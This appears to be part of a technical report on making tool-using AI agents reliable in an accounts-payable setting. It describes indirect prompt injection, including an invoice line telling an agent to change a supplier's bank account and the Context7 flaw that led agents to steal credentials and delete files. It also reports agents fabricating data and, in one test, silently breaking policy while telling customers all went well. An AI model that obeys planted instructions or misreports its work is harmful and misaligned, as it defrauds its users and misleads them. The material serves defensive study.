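Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test, with 90 questions, and found the same weakness in four leading commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible wrong answers that reached them. They adopted a wrong answer on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so small differences between the four mean little.

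In one experiment, stronger models deferred more to a tool's answers. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicts a research paper's subject from its citations. The smallest model that could use the tool reliably, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with the tool's prediction 60% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model agreed 98% of the time. The tool also offered a score designed to show when its prediction might be wrong, but in 83% of queries the larger model made only one call and never looked at the score.

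This result may not apply widely. The models were small, the experiment covered one kind of tool, and two models of similar size from other families agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. Those two were also less accurate than the tool, which suggests that disagreeing more often doesn't help unless an agent can tell when the tool is wrong.

General ability doesn't seem to give a model that skill. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete the first but decline or query the second. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. A model that completed the first task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second. When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of failures.

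Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may reach better answers without being more likely to report problems. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made two Qwen models less likely to adopt plausible errors with each of the three tools. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in text, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. These results seem to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than comparable models without extended reasoning. A likely explanation is that Kraishan counted only what the agents wrote after a call, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

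A company therefore can't treat a better model as a substitute for checking outputs.

### Verification prompts and reliability labels

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors and, in brackets, how accurate they were when the tool's answer was correct.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
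|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare returns with what you know | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify conflicting returns with more calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Telling agents to compare returns with their own knowledge reduced adoption of wrong returns most for search and sub-agents, but it also made agents reject good information. For search, it prevented 7.8 adoptions per 100 wrong returns and lost 3.3 correct answers per 100 right returns. If both mistakes are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile only when at least about 30% of returns are wrong, which would be a very poor tool. Telling agents to verify returns helps less but loses almost no correct answers, so it is a better default.

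Kraishan tested a similar idea on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and found no benefit. The agents noticed 59.6% of plausible wrong values when instructed to check briefly whether each result was as expected, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kraishan's instruction required only brief thought, while the one that worked for Yang and colleagues required more tool calls. The studies also measured different things, since an agent can avoid a wrong answer without remarking on it.

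Reliability labels had a similarly small effect. When Yang and colleagues marked wrong search results as "Low" reliability and told the models to take the label into account, the share of wrong results the models accepted fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "High" label, it was 74.9%. If the host has already identified a source as unreliable, it should withhold the result rather than just label it.

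More calls help only if they return better evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. In one experiment, agents that had received a wrong answer got a second attempt. When the second attempt returned clean data, agents that started over reached the right answer in 48 of 48 runs, and agents that reviewed the first attempt did so in 47 of 48. When the data was still corrupted, both methods scored 0 of 48.

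In a larger comparison of 118 tasks, the tool gave one wrong result and then worked normally. Agents succeeded in 89% of tasks with a single attempt and 100% when they did the whole task twice and kept the second answer. When they were given the first answer and told to verify it, they succeeded in 90%, possibly because seeing the wrong answer influenced them. A second attempt should therefore start without the first answer. Repeating the task roughly doubled the time in this test, from 17 to 36 seconds.

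Repeating a tool call is safe only if the call reads data. A tool may carry out an action but then return an error or a timeout, and an agent that repeats the call may pay a supplier twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore proposes that the host check whether the action has already taken effect before repeating the call.

### Checks that ordinary code can make

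Agents are unreliable judges of what they read, so wherever it can, the host should use ordinary code to check tool outputs before they enter the model's context. These checks take little compute, so the host can run them on every call.

**Schema and range.** The host confirms that each field has the right type and a believable value. A type check would reject "11" as the name of a chancellor, and a range check would question an invoice a hundred times larger than the supplier's usual bill. Neither check compares a value with the thing it describes. Tao and Yin give the example of a query for the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the correct amount, $450,000, but attaches it to Store A instead of Store B. A range check would accept the amount because it is a genuine figure.

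**Completeness.** The host compares the number of records received with the number that should exist. In the revenue example, a separate query for the row count would have shown that half the rows were missing. The expected count must come from a separate source because counting the rows in a truncated result can't reveal the missing ones. The host should also check for signs of further pages and for limits on result size. This check should come before more elaborate ones because it takes little effort and addresses the fault that caused the most fabrication.

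**Freshness.** The host checks when the data last changed at its source, because a server can fetch an old record and give it a new timestamp. The acceptable age depends on the data. A months-old record of a supplier's registered name can be acceptable, but an exchange rate may be useless after a day. Freshness matters most where the model has the least knowledge of its own. Yang and colleagues found that adoption of wrong search results rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. A dishonest operator can forge a timestamp, so this check mainly catches unintentional faults.

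**Recomputation.** The host repeats a calculation from the underlying records, using a few lines of ordinary code. This catches arithmetic errors that models often accept. When Yang and colleagues corrupted logarithms, for example, agents adopted 57% of the wrong results. But recomputing a total from incomplete data gives the same wrong total, so the completeness check has to come first. In the revenue example, the half-table would still add up to 32,000.

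### What a second source is worth

The checks so far use the tool's own data or simple facts about it. A second source can reveal errors in the data itself, but it is less useful if both sources tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two supplier databases are each wrong in 5% of lookups. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of lookups (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000. Now suppose that three-fifths of each database's errors have a shared cause, such as a common data feed. The shared cause makes both wrong in 3% of lookups (three-fifths of 5%). Each database's other errors, which affect 2% of lookups, rarely coincide and add only about 0.04 percentage points. Both databases are therefore wrong in about 3% of lookups, or about 300 in 10,000, roughly 12 times as often as with independent errors.

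| Result | Independent errors | Three-fifths share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| First database wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Both databases wrong | 25 | 304 |
| Only one database wrong | 950 | 392 |

The practical difference is larger than the middle row shows. Independent errors usually produce two different wrong account numbers, so a comparison would catch most of the 25. An error in a shared feed gives both databases the same wrong number, so the comparison shows a match.

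The databases with shared errors also disagree less often, in 392 cases compared with 950. A company that chose the pair of sources that agreed more often would therefore choose the worse pair. It should instead ask where each source gets its data. Two suppliers' websites may use the same registry, and two MCP servers may query the same database. A telephone call to a known contact at the supplier is slower, but it shares few causes of error with a website or an MCP server.

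When two sources disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which source is right. Agents handle such conflicts badly. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories that Liu and colleagues tested, and models succeeded on only 28% of pairs on average. The host should therefore compare the two values itself and hold the task if they differ, rather than let the agent choose between them.

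In some tasks, the agent could discard the doubtful result and continue from its own knowledge. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that this can be much better than using bad data. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate search results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 when every search returned misleading text. But discarding bad evidence helps only if the agent can answer reliably without it. If the agent needs a small supplier's current bank account, for example, it can't, and it should report that it has no answer.

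### A second model as a checker

A company can also ask another model to review the agent's answer. This costs more than running code, and a reviewer with no new evidence has little basis for a judgement.

Kaynar and colleagues learned this from the first version of their monitor, a program that supervises an agent. The monitor gave a model the agent's work and prompted it to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. Of the monitor's 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The researchers concluded that the model was judging correctness without any way to verify it. For example, a correct total often appears in none of the tool outputs because the agent calculated it, so a reviewer who doesn't repeat the calculation may mistake it for an invented number.

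The researchers then gave most of the work to ordinary code and left the model one narrow question. The new check has four stages:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool outputs. If it finds none of them, it vetoes the answer.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again, and then checks the new version.
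3. **Recomputation.** If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved and vetoes a mismatch. This happens before any grounding veto, so that a correct total isn't rejected for being absent from the outputs.
4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked. It does not judge whether the answer is true.

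A vetoed answer goes back to the agent with advice on how to correct it, and the agent can revise it once. A mistaken veto therefore causes some delay, but a correct answer is not necessarily lost.

The new monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth stage, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so code accounted for most of the gain in correct answers. The two Llama models benefited most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some vetoes were mistaken because the recomputation stage misread a task that needed a further step after the sum, such as a currency conversion.

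The improvement came only partly from the answer check. The monitor also tracked the agent's steps after an error and suggested what to do next, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. A company that copied only the four stages might see a smaller improvement.

The monitor also did little about silent ingestion. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the revenue example, the check passes because the code recomputes the total from the same incomplete rows that the agent received and gets the same 32,000. The monitor also became active only after an error had appeared, and a truncated result looks like a success. In 224 of 324 runs with this fault, it never acted. An instruction never to invent data didn't help either, because nothing indicated to the agents that any data was missing. A row count would detect the missing data and cost much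 less than a second model.

A second model is more useful when it sees evidence that the first did not. For an invoice, that means giving it the original page image without the extracted figures and comparing the two readings in code. The comparison should cover specific fields rather than the whole run. Kraishan found that even when nothing went wrong, two runs of the same agent on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

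### A person as the last check

A person is the most expensive checker but can do things the others can't, such as phoning the supplier or knowing that a delivery never arrived. But people also accept wrong output that looks normal. Kraishan compares the agents' behaviour with that of human operators of automated systems, who have long been known to miss errors when nothing in the presentation suggests one.

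A clerk who sees only the agent's summary has no more evidence than a reviewing model. The host should show the clerk the original document next to the extracted values, mark the check that failed, and send only cases that code could not settle. If the clerk had to go through all 2,840 warnings in the earlier example, most of them false, the real errors would be easy to miss.

### Checking an invoice total

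Suppose a supplier sends the manufacturer a two-page invoice with three lines, for £600, £400 and £250. The total before tax is £1,250, and the supplier's earlier invoices were all below £5,000. The extraction skill returns a total, and the host must decide whether the agent may use it. The second source is the purchase order, which the manufacturer's staff wrote before the invoice arrived.

| What went wrong | Total returned | Checks that miss it | Checks that catch it |
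|---|---|---|---|
| The skill lost the decimal point in the total | £125,000 | Schema | Range; recomputation; purchase order |
| The skill lost the decimal point in every amount | £125,000 | Schema; recomputation | Range; purchase order |
| The skill read only the first page | £1,000 | Schema; range; recomputation | Page count; purchase order |
| The supplier has since issued a corrected invoice for £1,150 | £1,250 | Schema; range; page count; recomputation | Freshness |
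| The skill attached the total to another supplier | £1,250 | Schema; range; page count; recomputation | Purchase order |
| The supplier charged more than the agreed price | £1,250 | Every check on the invoice alone | Purchase order |

In the second row, one fault affects both the total and the lines that should verify it, so the amounts still add up. This is the shared-cause problem within a single document. The third row repeats the revenue example, in which the skill correctly adds £600 and £400. Recomputing the sum gives the same £1,000 and doesn't reveal the error, but counting the pages does.

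Checking against the purchase order catches most of these errors because the order comes from the manufacturer's own records. That advantage disappears if the agent creates purchase orders from suppliers' emails, since a false price in an email could then appear in both documents. The purchase order may also be out of date, for example if the two companies later agreed a discount. In the fourth row, it might still show £1,250, which would make the old invoice look correct. The host would have to search the mailbox for a later invoice with the same reference.

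The host can run the schema, range, page-count, freshness and recomputation checks on every invoice and then compare the total with the purchase order. If everything agrees, the agent may draft the payment, which must still pass the gates on actions before any money moves. If something doesn't agree, the host holds the invoice and sends the clerk the original pages, the purchase order and the failed check. The clerk can look for a discount or a delivery charge if the difference is small, but should first look for a missing decimal point if the total is unusually large.

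## Keeping instructions hidden in tool outputs from steering the agent

An invoice can pass every check on its figures and still contain an instruction to the agent. It might be a line in small grey type under the payment terms, telling any automated system to replace the supplier's bank account number in the manufacturer's records with a new one. A clerk would ignore the line or phone the supplier. The agent reads it in the same context as the clerk's request, and may follow the instruction if it has a tool for editing supplier records. Later payments to that supplier would then go to the attacker.

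Hiding instructions in tool outputs to steer an agent is called indirect prompt injection. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits the term to Kai Greshake, who described the attack with colleagues in 2023. Unlike a false fact, such as an outdated account number, an injection is meant to change which actions the agent takes, not only the values it works with.

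### What a genuine source, a signature and a schema leave open

The invoice may really come from the supplier. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send it from there. Some invoicing software also copies customers' comments into a notes field, so the attacker may not need the mailbox.

A valid signature doesn't help either, because if the grey sentence was already in the PDF when the supplier signed it, the signature covers that sentence too.

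A schema gives partial protection. A field that accepts only a number can't hold a sentence, so an extraction skill that returns only a supplier number, a date and a total would keep the planted text away from the agent. But invoices also have item descriptions, payment terms and notes, which are meant to hold sentences, and the agent in this example also reads the email that the invoice came with.

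The company may not notice when hidden instructions have steered its agent. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, planted attacks in the last tool response of 200 tasks. Attempts to extract the user's information from OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 86% of the time, yet the share of tasks it completed fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%. A company that monitored only whether its agent finished its work would have seen almost no difference. The models in that study are now obsolete.

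### The Context7 flaw

Context7 is an MCP server from Upstash that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, it had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads. Its Custom Rules feature let library maintainers add instructions for AI assistants, for example to correct models that keep writing code for an old version of the library.

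In March 2026, the security company Noma disclosed that Context7 passed custom AI instructions to agents without sanitising them. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits the discovery to Noma's Eli Ainhorn. A developer only had to ask for help with a library for an attacker's instructions to make the agent collect credentials from the project's files, send them to a server the attacker controlled, and delete files on the developer's machine.

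The checks described so far would probably have found nothing wrong. Upstash did run the service, and an attacker could add the rules without changing the server's code or tool descriptions, so every stored hash would still have matched. The documentation that arrived with the rules could also have been accurate. Developers trusted Context7 as a source of documentation, but some of what it delivered came from people they knew nothing about.

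NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists all versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck scored it 6.4 out of 10, or medium. Within that score, VulnCheck rated the impact on Context7 itself as none and the impact on the systems connected to it as high. A company that patches in order of overall score could easily leave a flaw like this until late.

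Removing instructions from the service's output would be awkward because Custom Rules exists to deliver them. A filter would have to distinguish a maintainer's syntax advice from a request to open a credentials file, and an attacker can disguise such a request as advice.

### From AgentDojo to attackers who adapt

Most testing in this field grew from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. An agent gets one of 97 ordinary tasks, and some of the data it reads contains an instruction from an attacker. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both results are necessary because an agent that refuses everything would resist every attack without completing any of the user's tasks.

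AgentDojo's original weakness was its fixed set of attacks. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) wrote new attacks for the same environments and tested them on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. A low success rate for known attacks may therefore only reflect a lack of effort in designing them.

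Newer tests are meant to correct this. Gray Swan, an AI security company, built an Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with the UK and US government institutes and several AI developers. Its 28 scenarios use attacks that people devised against leading models. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that improves its attempts as it runs. The company publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. AgentDojo is now used mainly to test new defences, although VentureBeat found in 2026 that Meta was still using it for its open-weight models.

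### Training models to resist

The defence that requires the least work from a company is a model that ignores planted instructions, or injections. Developers train models to do this by giving them tasks with injections in the data and rewarding them for completing the user's task anyway. To produce the injections, OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other (*GPT-Red*, 2026). It needed a stronger attacker partly because its latest models already scored about as high as they could on the usual tests.

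An attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. In February 2026, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat.

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed recent results. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark against its own models and its competitors'. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

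| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the rate that Anthropic measured. Some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others, so a company can't work out its own risk from the average.

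Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with attackers who refine their methods. These results are for the model with extended thinking.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

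The attacker eventually succeeded in a third of the scenarios, which a buyer might not guess from the 0.56% for coding alone. The attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

Results since July come with less detail. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI reported the 97.13% score in October. That score implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which can't be compared with Anthropic's figures without the number of attempts.

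Gray Swan's tracker ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first in December, when attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models came close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. The gap between the top and bottom models matters far more to a company choosing a model than the order of the leaders.

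Training models to resist injected instructions seems to have little effect on how many tasks they complete. OpenAI claims that its hardened models remain highly capable. But Anthropic's injection results don't include how often the model wrongly disregards legitimate content, so the downside of this training is harder to judge than the benefit.

A low failure rate does not guarantee safety. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection, and David C holds the same view. Anthropic replies that its tests deliberately favor the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target's system is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

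That reply is fair for an attacker with a single target. But someone who emails the same invoice text to 5,000 companies makes 5,000 attempts without trying any company twice, and at a success rate of 0.2%, about ten would work. A resistant model is still worth having, and models are improving. Attack success rates in the browsing test fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5 in about two months. But the manufacturer shouldn't let even a resistant model decide alone whether to edit supplier records.

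### Filters that screen tool outputs

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads each tool output before the agent does. If it finds something that looks like an instruction, the host withholds the output, removes the suspicious part or stops the task. The company can add a filter without changing its agent or its model.

Suppose a filter detects 99% of malicious outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and that one output in 1,000 is malicious. In 100,000 outputs, it would perform as follows.

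| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%. The share is this low even though the filter meets its stated accuracy, because harmless outputs are so common that 1% of them greatly outnumber the attacks. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. In most companies, injections are probably much rarer than one in 1,000 outputs, which would make the share of true alarms even lower.

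False alarms also stop legitimate work. If a task involves 20 tool outputs and the host stops at any alarm, a 1% false-alarm rate per output interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks. The host can interrupt fewer tasks by removing only the suspicious passage, but then the agent may be missing something it needs.

The example also assumes that the filter keeps detecting 99% of attacks, which is unlikely once attackers know about it. They can often obtain the same filter, or a similar one, and reword their text until it passes, while the false alarms continue as before. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this approach against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including several filters. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original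 evaluations.

Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, have a mixed record. In the coding test, they reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Mythos 5, the share barely changed (0.45% to 0.41%), and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer, the attacker succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios without probes and 8 of 14 with them.

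Results were much better when Anthropic combined probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both, no browsing attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, and attacks on the much weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded in only one. The Decoder's headline about the Opus 5 result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes too far. A true failure rate of about 2% would still be statistically plausible after no failures in 129 scenarios, and the attacker had only ten attempts at each.

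So filters are worth using only for what they add to other defences. A filter stops crude and recycled attacks with little effort, and a company can learn from its log that someone is attempting an attack. When the filter flags an invoice, the manufacturer could therefore hold that one for the clerk, but it shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that an invoice is free of hidden instructions.

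### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Trained resistance and filters both depend on a model recognising an attack. Another approach avoids this dependence by designing the agent so that text from outside can't choose its actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops Simon Willison's earlier idea of giving one model access to tools and having another read untrusted text.

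Suppose the clerk asks a CaMeL version of the accounts-payable agent to draft a payment for today's invoice from a particular supplier.

1. **Planning.** A planning model receives the clerk's request and the list of tools, but no emails or invoices. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total, gets the supplier's account number from the manufacturer's own records and drafts the payment.
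2. **Running the program.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the program line by line. It fetches the invoice with the grey sentence in it. The planning model doesn't see the result.
3. **Reading.** A second model reads the invoice and returns the total. It has no tools and must answer in the form that the program specifies, in this case a number. The grey sentence may confuse this model, but the model has no way to edit a supplier record.
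4. **Labelling.** The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. The labels carry over, so if the program adds tax to the total, the result still has the label "from the invoice".
5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy that the company has written. The policy might allow an amount to come from an invoice but require the account number to come from the manufacturer's records. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

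The planted request fails at the first step, however it is worded, because the program was finished before anything read the invoice and has no line that edits supplier records.

The labels guard against a subtler attack. Suppose the program also emails the supplier a confirmation, and the planted text is meant to get other suppliers' prices included in it. The email is part of the plan, but the prices are labelled as internal, so the policy blocks the program from sending them outside the company.

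On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling, which makes each task cost more. Some tasks fail because the planning model can't write a suitable program without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file and adjust to an unexpected layout, but CaMeL's planner has to predict the layout in advance.

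This design arguably gives up much of what makes agents useful, and someone has to write policies that don't ask the clerk for confirmation too often. These are serious problems for a general assistant that may get any request, but they matter less in accounts payable, where the same few steps recur every day and a dozen policies might cover nearly all of them. Completing seven fewer tasks in 100 seems acceptable there, since a clerk can finish those by hand.

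### How Progent, IPIGuard and FIDES differ

Three other designs from 2025 restrict the agent at different points. All three are more flexible than CaMeL because they let the agent see more of the data than CaMeL's planner does.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A rule might allow the agent to draft payments but forbid it to edit supplier records. Shen and colleagues classify Progent as a defence that applies least privilege while the agent runs. Its developers reported in the first version of their paper that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. Progent doesn't need a new kind of agent, so it is probably the easiest of these designs to add to an existing system. But its protection is only as good as its rules, which a person can write or a model can generate from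 the user's request. Using a model saves work but makes security depend on a model's judgement again.

IPIGuard, by An, Zhang and colleagues, has the model plan its tool calls as a graph before it reads any outside data. The agent then follows the graph and can add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, IPIGuard balanced completing tasks and blocking attacks better than the defences they compared it with. However, it doesn't track where each argument comes from. It has an extra step for hidden instructions that use a tool already in the graph, but that step relies on the model's behaviour.

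FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, labels data as CaMeL does, but its planning model keeps working as results arrive. FIDES stores untrusted text outside the planner's context where it can. If the planner has to read the text, FIDES marks the whole context as untrusted and refuses certain actions from then on. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as preventing injection deterministically, meaning that ordinary code makes the decision and the result is the same however the attacker words the text. However, an agent that reads one email early in a task may then be unable to finish it.

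All four designs can stop the grey sentence on the invoice from steering the agent. They differ more when the clerk asks the agent to update a supplier's phone number from a letter that also asks for a change of bank account, because the task now requires editing the supplier's record.

| Design | What happens to the new account number | What the company must get right |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The label shows that it came from the letter, so the policy can block it | Policies and labels |
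| FIDES | The agent has read an untrusted letter, so the policy can block the edit | Policies and labels |
| IPIGuard | The edit is in the plan, so the new number may go through | The model's handling of arguments |
| Progent | A rule that allows changes only to phone numbers blocks it; a broader rule lets it through | Rules for individual fields |

FIDES might also block the phone number, which the clerk does want to change. For records that control where money goes, tracking the origin of each value seems worth the extra work. Progent's rules may be enough for a tool that only searches documents, as long as the agent can't send what it finds to an outsider.

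### When the task is to follow the data

The separating designs assume that the user's request determines what the agent should do, but some requests leave that to text the agent hasn't read yet. A clerk may ask the agent to complete the steps in a supplier's registration email, and AgentDojo includes a task in which the user wants the agent to carry out a list of actions in an email. The agent can't plan these steps without reading the email, and once it takes its plan from the email, the sender controls what it does. Context7's Custom Rules raise the same problem, because a developer may want the agent to follow a maintainer's advice.

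The host can reduce the problem by extracting the steps, showing them to the clerk, and treating them as a trusted request once the clerk approves them. For common tasks, the company could also allow a short list of actions, such as filling in a form or attaching a certificate, and reject everything else. Both methods make handing over the whole job less convenient. They also depend on the clerk recognising a bad step among nine reasonable ones.

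CaMeL is not designed to detect false data in a permitted field. If the policy allows the amount to come from the invoice, an attacker can change £1,250 to £1,450. The plan is unchanged, the label is correct and the policy permits the payment, so only a comparison with the purchase order would reveal the extra £200. False data can also affect which of the plan's existing actions the program takes. If the program holds disputed invoices and pays the rest, a false statement that the supplier has settled the dispute will cause it to pay the invoice.

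Planted text can also mislead a person without affecting any tool call. If the clerk asks for a summary of a supplier's emails, an attacker can try to make the summary omit a complaint or describe a fraudulent request as routine. CaMeL's guarantee does not cover these attacks. It also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planning model reads them before it writes the program.

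A real supplier may announce a change of bank on an invoice in much the same words a fraudster would use. CaMeL can keep the agent from acting on the announcement, but it cannot distinguish a genuine announcement from a fraudulent one. The clerk still has to phone the supplier, using a number that didn't come from the invoice.

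## Checking actions before they take effect and recovering from a compromise

Each of the earlier checks misses some faults, so the manufacturer also needs to check the actions the agent proposes before they take effect. This check can catch a bad action, such as a payment to the wrong account, without anyone knowing whether the cause was a poisoned tool description, a stale record or the model's own mistake.

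### How a gate works

A gate is a check, usually in ordinary code, that an action must pass before it takes effect. When the agent proposes a call, the host holds it while the gate compares the arguments with the company's rules and with records the agent can't edit. The gate then permits the call, refuses it and returns the reason to the model, or escalates it to a person. A company can also combine gates with designs that separate data from control, such as CaMeL, which check where each value came from.

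A gate can enforce only rules that code can check. Code can check whether a payment exceeds the purchase order, but not whether the supplier did the work well.

### What gates changed in an airline test

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the public benchmark τ²-bench. The agent receives a written policy covering, for example, which bookings customers may cancel, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool cancels any existing booking. An agent can therefore break the policy, get no error and tell the customer that everything went well.

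In 78% of GPT-4o mini's observed failures, the database ended up in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. The agent failed about 70% of its runs, so these silent failures would account for more than half of all its runs.

The researchers then added four gates, each a short function that reads the proposed call and the database. They block cancellations that the fare rules forbid, changes to the number of passengers, wrong baggage charges, and edits to any record the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent sees the reason and can try something else.

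| Measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, successful runs (of 250) | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat (of 750) | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, successful runs (of 250) | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1% with GPT-4o mini, while the small rise in the other 24 could be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because it comes from a single run and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

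Gates helped most when someone lied to the agent. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate looks up the booking, so its decision doesn't depend on what the customer says.

The gates add no model calls, so they cost little to run, but writing their rules correctly takes more effort. When the researchers audited each block, they found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. In one task, the agent was repeatedly refused and never found a permitted way to finish. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks with gates than without them. In a separate test on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules, gates did not improve results, and a bug in one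 gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

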